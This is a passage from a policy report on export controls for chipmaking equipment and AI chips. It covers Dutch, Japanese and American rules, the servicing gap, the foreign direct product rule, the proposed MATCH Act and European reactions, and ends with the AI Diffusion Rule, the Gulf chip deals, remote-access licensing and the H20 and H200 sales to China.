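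| Named or advanced factories | Entity List, plus the test of what a factory makes | None named; applicants must identify the end user | None named in the equipment rules; separate end-user list |
| Components and software | Restricted for listed machines and advanced factories | Specially designed parts and software for listed machines | Programs for listed equipment |
| Servicing | Needs a licence at advanced factories, including the work of American engineers | Licence for specially designed parts, software and technology for listed machines | No general control on servicing |

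If an advanced Chinese factory orders a cleaning machine that is on no country's control list, an American supplier needs a licence and will probably not get one, while a Dutch or Japanese supplier usually needs no licence. This difference would remain even if the three countries had identical equipment lists.

The allied rules also cover more destinations. A Dutch company that ships a listed machine to a buyer in Southeast Asia must apply for a licence and identify the end user. This gives officials a chance to stop diversion before the machine leaves.

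A government can also list a machine and still allow its export. The Dutch government told parliament in May 2026 that an export control is not an export ban and that it judges every application on its merits (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). This probably explains why ASML's immersion exports to China were still only partly restricted in June 2026, as van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026) reported. All three governments can say they control immersion machines, but a Chinese buyer's chances still depend on how officials treat the application.

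### The servicing gap

The widest difference concerns machines that Chinese factories already own. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in an advanced Chinese factory without an American licence. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service advanced machines in such factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

ASML, though, needs a Dutch licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines, including those it sold before the restrictions began, as the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed in Reuters' *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China*. Klever told the Tweede Kamer that the Netherlands controls servicing through export restrictions on specially designed parts, software and technology.

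Under the Dutch rule, an ASML engineer can clean and adjust a listed machine without a licence, provided the work involves no controlled export. ASML needs a licence to send a specially designed replacement part, and the government decides each application separately. Older machines outside the list need no licence, even if they are in an advanced factory. *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (The Economist, July 2026) reported that export controls did not cover most of ASML's older DUV tools, parts and services for China.

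Public records do not show how much servicing the Dutch government has refused. When members of parliament asked how many licences for parts were in force for machines in China, Klever replied that the government does not comment on individual licences for specific destinations, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024). Japanese law, which applies to Tokyo Electron, has no general control on servicing chip factories, but the company's new equipment and the associated programs may need licences.

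ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and carry out preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk. A DUV machine's laser wears out and needs replacing. Etching and deposition machines use up gases and parts. An immersion machine has to keep its patterns aligned to within a few nanometres, so even slight wear can reduce the number of working chips before the machine stops.

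Forecasts differ on how quickly a factory would suffer. IO+ reports that yields would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, while some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect all the machines to be unusable within a year. American toolmakers lost the right to service advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, and those factories were still making AI chips for Huawei in 2026. This is only a partial test of the forecasts, because the factories still had support from ASML and Tokyo Electron. It does not show that they could do without all foreign suppliers.

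ChinaTalk doubts that a complete withdrawal would stop production quickly. Most field engineers are Chinese, and ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally or use subcontractors. Many would stay in China and could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton make the lasers for DUV machines, but Beijing RSLaser might supply substitutes, and unauthorised vendors already sell copied parts. Critics cited by IO+ say Chinese engineers could also take apart some of the more than 300 ASML machines thought to be running in the country to learn how to copy them.

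These objections make a sudden collapse less likely, but servicing still matters because a local engineer cannot easily replace a precision part that only a few companies make. Controlling those parts would probably give the allies more influence than banning engineers' visits, and the Netherlands already has the legal power to block exports of many of the parts.

### Patient diplomacy or lost time

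Supporters of patient diplomacy can point to the controls the allies adopted. Within a year of the American controls, the Netherlands and Japan had both restricted new sales of advanced equipment under their existing laws. The Netherlands then extended its list twice and took over licensing that Washington had been doing, and its most important entries were adopted across the EU. ASML expected to get no licences to sell its best immersion machines to China in 2024, which is stronger evidence than the lists themselves because it concerns sales that did not happen. Soon after the January 2023 deal, CSIS called it a major diplomatic achievement for all three countries.

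Critics in Washington point to the allies' delays. Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the American ones, and the first Dutch controls almost 11 months after. The Netherlands added older immersion machines after 23 months and the inspection tools after almost 30. Chinese companies used the delays to build up stocks. The gap for the older immersion machines was shorter in practice, because the United States already required licenses for some of the sales.

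More than half of the delay before the first Dutch controls came after the governments reached their agreement in late January 2023. The Dutch order did not take effect until September. Schreinemacher announced it in March, and the government then drafted the technical entries and gave companies time to prepare. When a government announces a control months before it begins, customers know exactly how long they have to buy. In September 2024, having consulted the industry beforehand, the Dutch government introduced new controls one day after publishing them. It could perhaps have shortened the wait in 2023 in the same way.

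The allies sometimes imposed controls before the United States did. The Netherlands blocked EUV exports to China in 2019, when American firms could still sell advanced etching machines there. In his questions to Klever, Dassen said the United States restricted those machines in October 2022 only after Dutch companies had pressed for equal treatment. Klever neither confirmed nor denied this. If Dassen was right, Dutch firms had already borne some of the costs that American officials later wanted everyone to share.

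The case for patience is therefore strongest for new sales of the most advanced machines. It is weaker for older immersion machines, which Chinese factories could buy for longer, and weakest for servicing, where the countries still differ almost four years after the agreement. ChinaTalk writes that the United States restricted its own companies assuming its allies would follow, and that they did so only in part. But it is unclear whether the Netherlands and Japan ever promised to stop servicing. In 2023, CSIS speculated that the deal covered expert services, but the governments have published nothing that settles the question.

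Members of the US Congress now want to close the gap through the MATCH Act. The Dutch government replied in May 2026 that it shares its partners' security concerns but that each country must decide its own export controls.

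## American rules that reach foreign-made goods, and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands and Japan decide which machines their companies may sell to China, but American law can apply to the same machines. BIS can claim control over a foreign-made good if it contains enough American parts or if its maker relied on American technology. BIS has mostly avoided making these claims against close allies. The MATCH Act would require it to do so if the allies did not tighten their own rules.

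### Two tests for a foreign-made machine

The first test, in section 734.4 of the US Export Administration Regulations, measures American content:

American share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished machine

A foreign-made machine usually comes under American control if its share of controlled American content is above 25 percent, or 10 percent for embargoed countries such as Iran. Content counts as controlled if it would need an American licence when shipped to the same destination on its own. Lawyers call the permitted share "de minimis", and BIS sets it at zero for a few sensitive goods.

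The second test is the foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9. A good can come under American control, whatever its share of American parts, if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule has several versions, each limited to certain goods, destinations or buyers. In 2020 BIS used one to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. Chipmaking machines meet the test easily, because a listed machine need only contain a chip made with American tools, which almost every chip factory uses.

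Suppose a Dutch company sells an immersion lithography machine for $50 million to an advanced chip factory in China. The machine has an overlay of 2.0 nanometres and contains controlled American parts worth $7.5 million.

1. The American share is 7.5 ÷ 50, or 15 percent. This is below 25 percent, so the machine passes the ordinary content test.
2. Since late 2023 the limit has been zero for immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres if they are going to an advanced factory. But this special limit does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024.
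3. The machine contains chips made with American tools, and it is a listed type bound for China. It therefore meets the foreign direct product test that BIS added in December 2024.
4. BIS exempts exports of such machines from the Netherlands, so the seller needs only a Dutch licence.

If the company instead ships the same machine from a country that has no exemption and has not listed it, the company needs an American licence under steps 2 and 3, even though the 15 percent share still passes the ordinary test. Removing American parts would not end the need for a licence unless the company could also replace every chip made with American tools.

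These thresholds have been stable. ChinaTalk noted in 2026 that BIS had not substantively changed its chip and equipment controls since December 2024.

### The December 2024 rule and its exemptions

On 2 December 2024 BIS added two versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers listed types of advanced equipment going to China or another country under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment, including less advanced machines, when the buyer is a Chinese chip company specially marked on the Entity List. BIS also cut the content limit to zero for machines in these categories that contain certain American chips.

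The rule exempts exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Most of them make no advanced chipmaking equipment, so the Dutch and Japanese exemptions matter most. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt. The exemption depends on where a shipment starts, so a Japanese toolmaker that ships from a plant in Singapore cannot rely on Japan's exemption.

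American officials can use the exemption as a bargaining tool. An ally that adopts comparable controls keeps the right to decide its own companies' export applications. If it refuses, Washington decides, and the companies may lose the sales anyway. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had warned allies it might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying China. The Netherlands listed the older immersion machines that September and received its exemption in December. This sequence is consistent with a bargain, but it doesn't establish how much the threat mattered.

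The exemption gives the United States less leverage over an ally once it has been granted. It has no expiry date, and the ally does not have to restrict the work of service engineers to keep it. BIS could remove a country from the list, but that would reopen the dispute the exemption settled.

### HBM and the Korean factories in China

The December 2024 rule also controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS measures HBM by its bandwidth density, the amount of data it can move each second per square millimetre of its area. Shipping HBM to China requires a licence if its density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Memory already packaged with a processor does not count separately, because BIS assesses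 the finished product as an AI chip.

Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea. Their factories use American tools and software, so the foreign direct product rule applies to HBM they sell to China, regardless of Korean law. South Korea therefore bears much of the cost of this American control.

Both companies also own memory factories in China. Samsung makes flash storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash storage in Dalian. The October 2022 controls would have cut these factories off from American equipment, but BIS gave the companies a one-year authorisation. In October 2023 it replaced this with an open-ended permission called validated end-user status, which let them import approved equipment without separate licences.

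BIS withdrew the permission in August 2025, effective at the end of that year. It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. South Korea's trade ministry replied that stable operation of the factories mattered to global supply chains and that it would keep negotiating. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Washington had approved the companies' equipment imports for 2026. Annual approval keeps the factories running but lets Washington change the terms each year. A chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so its owners would prefer a longer permission.

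### What the MATCH Act would require

Two texts of the bill are public. The first is the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April by Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. The second is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Republican Michael Baumgartner offered at a committee meeting later that month as a replacement for his own bill's text. Both texts apply to "countries of concern", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the House text allows the State Department to add others.

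| Provision | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Equipment that countries of concern cannot make in sufficient volume and quality, including all immersion DUV machines | A similar test, with a minimum list based on existing controls |
| Factories | Chinese-owned advanced factories; all sites of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and Chinese toolmakers | Advanced factories in countries of concern; restricted sites of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC; Chinese toolmakers |
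| Licences for machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Controls on a non-matching ally's goods | After officials certify that diplomacy has failed | Unless officials certify that all allies have matched |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

Under the Senate bill, whether a type of machine is covered depends on whether producers in countries of concern can meet 75 percent of those countries' current demand with machines as good as the market leader's. To meet that standard, a Chinese machine would have to be one that makers of advanced chips elsewhere would be willing to choose, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. Some equipment is covered from the start, including tools for etching at very low temperatures, tools for depositing cobalt, and anything that already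 needs an American licence.

Lithography machines would stay covered for a long time under such a test, because Chinese-made ones meet only about 1 percent of China's needs, according to CSIS. Coverage is less certain for etching and deposition machines. ChinaTalk puts the Chinese versions at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though it doubts that Chinese companies could make enough of them quickly.

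Both texts use the broadest possible versions of the two tests for foreign goods. They cover every item with any American content, and every item with a chip presumably designed or made using American technology. In the example above, an American share of 15 percent, or even 0.1 percent, would no longer help the Dutch seller.

**Covered factories.** At the listed factories, the controls cover almost anything that American export law can reach, not just the listed machines. The Senate definition also includes partners that have a joint venture or joint research agreement with a named company. It does not require these partners to be in China, so read literally, it could cover a European laboratory that does research with Huawei, which the sponsors may not have intended. The House text has no such clause.

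Both texts would give Korean factories in China some protection by excluding any factory that exists when the bill becomes law and is still owned by a company from outside the countries of concern. Samsung could not count on the exclusion for a new factory in China, and SK Hynix's Wuxi factory would lose it if sold to a Chinese buyer. The Senate text also preserves the Commerce Department's existing powers, so the companies would still need their annual approvals.

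Both bills define servicing to cover installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice, whether in person or remote. At the covered factories, the bills would close the servicing gap left by the Dutch and Japanese rules. The Senate bill sets a policy of denying licences for servicing at those factories.

**The test for allies.** Under the Senate bill, Commerce and State Department officials have 60 days after it becomes law to list the machines and factories. They must start negotiating with supplier countries immediately, brief Congress by day 90, and decide by day 150 whether each country has matched the American controls. An ally can pass with different rules if they have "the same practical effect". The bill is inconsistent about what an ally must control, because its instructions to negotiators mention only covered equipment while its test for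 allies mentions all chipmaking equipment.

Officials can extend the deadline once if an ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps under its own law. The Defense and Energy Departments must agree, and officials must tell Congress what they have done to stop China from stockpiling machines in the meantime. An ally could have at most 240 days under the Senate bill and 300 under the House substitute.

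**What Commerce must do.** Commerce would have to tighten controls on American equipment even if every ally matched. For an ally that failed the test, it would have to do three more things:

1. Control the ally's listed machines throughout the countries of concern, directly or by restricting the American components they need.
2. Require licences for servicing at the covered factories.
3. Prohibit exports from that ally to those factories of anything American law can reach.

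The House substitute adds a requirement that BIS write to the heads of allied firms that make the machines and their components, setting out their obligations and the penalties. If an ally later adopted matching controls, Commerce could lift the American ones, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. Under the House text, an ally can weaken its rules through its licensing practice as well as by changing its law, so Dutch decisions on individual licences, which are confidential, could become subject to American review.

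The Senate bill and the House substitute differ in how the controls begin, a difference ChinaTalk understates when it calls the two versions identical in substance and different mainly in tone. Under the Senate bill, Commerce must act against an ally only after officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm American security. An administration could avoid a dispute by not certifying this, although Congress could object that the bill requires a decision on every country. Under the House substitute, the controls take effect unless officials certify that all the allies have complied. ChinaTalk also expects the bill to make the controls almost permanent, which is true of the Senate version but hard to reconcile with the House's five-year limit.

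### Status in the defence bill

Baumgartner's original House bill also gave allies 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion with the MATCH*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters then sought to pass it faster through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

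In July the measure entered the Senate's draft manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defence bill. The amendment also contained two other chip bills, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. But Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran, according to a newsletter shared by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

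Negotiations over the final text continued into late November. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees called for it to include the MATCH Act, and on 25 November Ricketts's office told Zhang that it expected the Act to be included. The next day Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that his first priority was to get the measure out of the defence bill. He said its link to the bill had made its adoption in the near term much more likely, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

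At the start of December 2026, the MATCH Act was still a proposal attached to unfinished legislation. Allies had no deadline to meet, and negotiators could still change the number of days, the machines covered or officials' role in triggering the controls.

### The dispute over the bill

Supporters mainly want to prevent backfilling. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington campaign group, describes the bill as closing "the allied gap". On fair competition, ChinaTalk reports that servicing machines in China can bring an allied company as much as 25 percent of its income.

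Another argument for putting the equipment controls into law is that they would be harder to undo. A president can now relax them by changing regulations, but would need Congress to change a law. A law would reassure allies who fear that Washington will persuade them to give up sales and then strike its own deal with Beijing. It would also give American negotiators less room to bargain, and CSIS notes that the administration has been seeking better relations with China.

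The Dutch government objects mainly to the threat of American jurisdiction. A spokesperson for the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the remark from Politico. Supporters can answer that the bill puts diplomacy first and leaves licensing with any ally that matches American controls, and that the United States may set conditions on the use of its own technology.

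That answer is more convincing for a machine with an American light source than for one linked to the United States only by a chip made on an American tool. A limit of zero percent would let Washington claim authority over almost any modern machine. The Dutch complaint is justified even though the bill allows time for talks, because an ally could keep its licensing system only by using it as Congress wished.

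European officials also deny that there is a gap to close. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said after a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November that the EU and its members had effective controls and that there was "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). His claim may be true of machines that already need a licence, but it does not address the American complaint about servicing.

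Some European politicians see a double standard in the AI chip sales to China that Washington still allows. The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis said this "doesn't make any sense". The AI OVERWATCH Act would partly address this complaint, because Congress would restrict chips and machines in the same package. If the final defence bill kept the MATCH Act but dropped the chip restrictions, the complaint would be much stronger.

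Germany has a stake in the bill because two of ASML's suppliers, Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the bill would put a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies and could disrupt chip supply chains. The House substitute directs officials to consider adding optics, lasers and DUV light sources to the list, so German suppliers could face direct controls as well as lower orders from ASML. Supporters reply that American companies have borne a similar burden for four years. That is a fair point about toolmakers, but Germany already restricts some chipmaking equipment and would bear the consequences of a decision made mainly in The Hague.

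The deadline is a particular problem for Japan. The bill could affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, and Japan would need time to pass the legislation that CSIS expects a binding arrangement to require. The House's longer deadline and both extension clauses partly address this problem. After the 2023 agreement, Japan's controls took effect in about 175 days and the Dutch controls in about 215, so both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. Those governments were adding machines to lists under existing laws, however. Japan lacks the power to control servicing for chip factories, and creating it would probably take longer.

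ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. CSIS makes a similar case and wants China to stay dependent on Western equipment. But China had already told its chip factories in December 2025 to get at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. The MATCH Act would therefore add less incentive than Dassen implies, although losing ASML's sales and support altogether would leave Chinese factories with fewer reasons to delay switching to domestic equipment.

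CSIS also warns about memory prices, which rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML equipment, and a sudden loss of servicing could reduce their output while AI data centres are buying most of the world's memory. Supporters would consider that a success, since the Senate bill names both companies as important to China's military, but American buyers would be among those paying the higher prices.

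Even a mandatory law would depend on enforcement. The United States could fine ASML, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, but ChinaTalk thinks the administration would probably do as little as the law allowed. It also finds the bill unclear on whether independent suppliers could still deliver lasers for machines that ASML could no longer service. If enforcement were weak or those deliveries continued, the allies would still suffer the bill's political damage, but China would lose less than the bill's sponsors hope.

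### How Europe might respond

The Dutch government has focused on keeping the bill from becoming law. It sent ministers to Washington twice in a short period around June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November it took the dispute to the EU. Ten Dutch lawmakers proposed a motion asking the government to press the Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

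Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at the 30 November meeting. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who joined by video, agreed to keep talking but stressed that the initiative came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. Poland's deputy economy minister urged the two sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other. Sefcovic offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

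One possible response is the EU Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, which the EU adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause them. The MATCH Act is not in the annex, but the Commission could add it unless the European Parliament or the member states objected.

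ASML would then face conflicting orders. Suppose a Chinese factory asked it to repair an immersion machine and BIS refused a licence. If ASML did the repair, it could lose access to American technology, including the light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in California. If ASML refused because of the American rule, it would break European law. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply by arguing that defying the American rule would cause serious damage, but granting such permission widely would defeat the purpose of the European statute.

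The statute has worked poorly against this kind of pressure. The EU updated the annex in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth far more to them. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland that a company may generally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company acted to obey an American law listed in the annex, it must prove that it had another motive. Defying American rules would be even harder for ASML, which depends on American components, than it was for companies with business in Iran.

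The statute would not stop the Dutch government from refusing a licence under its own law. The Netherlands could therefore spare ASML the conflict by controlling the same repairs itself, and the MATCH Act is meant to get it to do so.

The EU also has an Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which allows tariffs and limits on access to public contracts when another country uses trade measures to force a policy change. A deadline backed by export restrictions appears to fit that description. Using the instrument would put the burden on American exporters instead of subjecting ASML to two conflicting laws, but it would need the support of a qualified majority of member states. It could also endanger the EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States, which is still being implemented and which France hopes to extend with tariff exemptions for wine.

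## Which countries may buy AI chips, and on what terms

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so the US government can offer or withhold other governments' access to them. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to manage access through a single set of global rules. The Trump administration dropped those rules four months later and began making separate deals. In November 2026 it added licence requirements for chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

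### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 15 January 2025. It created a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips and relaxed it by different amounts for three groups of countries.

| Group | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners (18 besides the United States) | Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No quantity limit for companies headquartered in the group |
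| Middle group (most of the world) | Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, India, United Arab Emirates | Quota for each country, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Applicants should expect refusal |

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

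Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import about 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, up to the end of 2027. A buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the quota. BIS offered to double a country's quota if its government signed an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

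Data centre operators could get more chips by becoming validated end users, a status BIS gave to companies it had vetted. One version of the status allowed an operator about 320,000 chips in a single country over two years. Another let a company from the close-partner group build in many countries, provided it put no more than 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. To qualify, operators had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, report regularly to BIS, and limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

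Suppose a Polish cloud company wanted 10,000 H100s for a data centre near Warsaw, and BIS had already licensed 700 million TPP of Poland's quota.

1. The order comes to about 158 million TPP. This is far above 26.9 million, so the company cannot use the exception for small orders.
2. Only 90 million TPP of the quota is left. The company should expect BIS to refuse a licence for the full order.
3. If Poland signs an agreement with the United States, its quota doubles to 1,580 million TPP and the order fits.
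4. The company can instead apply to become a validated end user. The order would be well within that limit, but the company would first have to meet the security standards.

A German company placing the same order for a site near Berlin would have faced no quota. The rule put 10 EU members in the top group and 17 in the middle, although goods move freely among all 27. The European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maros Sefcovic said that EU purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States and no threat to its security. Poland, which spends heavily on American weapons, protested at being ranked below its neighbours. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would doubt whether American companies could supply them and might turn to China.

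BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The regulations remained in place, unenforced, for another 18 months. Exporters still needed licences to export to about 40 countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

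### Deals with the Gulf states

President Trump was visiting the Gulf when BIS made its announcement. During the trip, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed an AI cooperation framework and announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return for access to chips, the UAE promised to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS says the UAE has since reaffirmed that commitment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to two AI companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

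In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE much better terms by moving it from two restricted country groups to Country Group A:5, which consists mainly of close American partners. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS approves individual organisations under the new system, so the chip trade is not open to every Emirati buyer. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* lists G42, its subsidiary Core42 and the investment company MGX among those named in the American notice, along with Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other American companies operating in the UAE. Approved buyers no longer need a separate licence for each purchase.

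The Commerce Department gave the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's promise to prevent diversion as reasons for the upgrade. Approving companies individually lets Washington cut off one company without downgrading the whole country. But other governments cannot look up what they would have to do or offer to get the same treatment. Under the Diffusion Rule, Poland could calculate what it would gain by aligning its export controls. The UAE's terms depended partly on money that few other countries could match.

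The Trump administration also wants American companies to sell complete AI systems abroad. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. The government can offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic help for the packages it selects, but the companies must still comply with export controls and obtain any licences they need. The programme's main purpose is to get other countries to build on American technology before Chinese suppliers reach them. A government that accepts a package may find it expensive to change suppliers later, which could give Washington influence over it without a treaty.

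### Remote access through other countries' data centres

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent it in a data centre abroad. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware or software. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres serving customers in China.

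BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS decides applications case by case.

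If a data centre in Germany rents 600 H200s to a Chinese company, it provides about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the operator also rents the company 300 chips at a French site that shares work with the first, BIS counts the two sites together. The total is then about 14.2 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence. It would need one even if it had bought the chips years earlier, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer.

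A small data centre can also need a licence. If it rents 300 of its 500 H200s to a Chinese company, it provides less than 5 million TPP, but the company uses 60 percent of its capacity. BIS maintains that its October 2023 rules already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has urged companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many of them had relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud computing.

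Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company. Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, so a Chinese social media company can still rent thousands of chips to rank videos for its users. The exemption does not cover systems that generate videos.

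BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. A court might accept that BIS can set conditions when a chip is exported but doubt that it can regulate a foreign operator that later rents the chip to someone else. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement.

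The same rule introduced a licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Holland & Knight list the UAE as a sixth destination, with an exception for approved organisations, although BIS names only five in its summary. The UAE entry probably preserves the terms agreed in July, since the UAE is no longer in the country groups that automatically need licences.

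In the same document, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its quotas and its control on model weights. WilmerHale notes that the new threshold for remote access is less than half the old allowance for small orders, which makes the replacement stricter in that respect. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The Biden administration had offered larger quotas to governments that cooperated, whereas this rule relies mainly on the threat of worse terms.

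### The H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its chip limits in October 2023. The H20 has modest computing power but fast memory, which makes it more useful for running AI models than for training them. The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. In July it reversed course and promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

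Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under the conditions on quantity and testing described earlier. The government also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which enter the United States for testing on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the tariff when the chips arrive.

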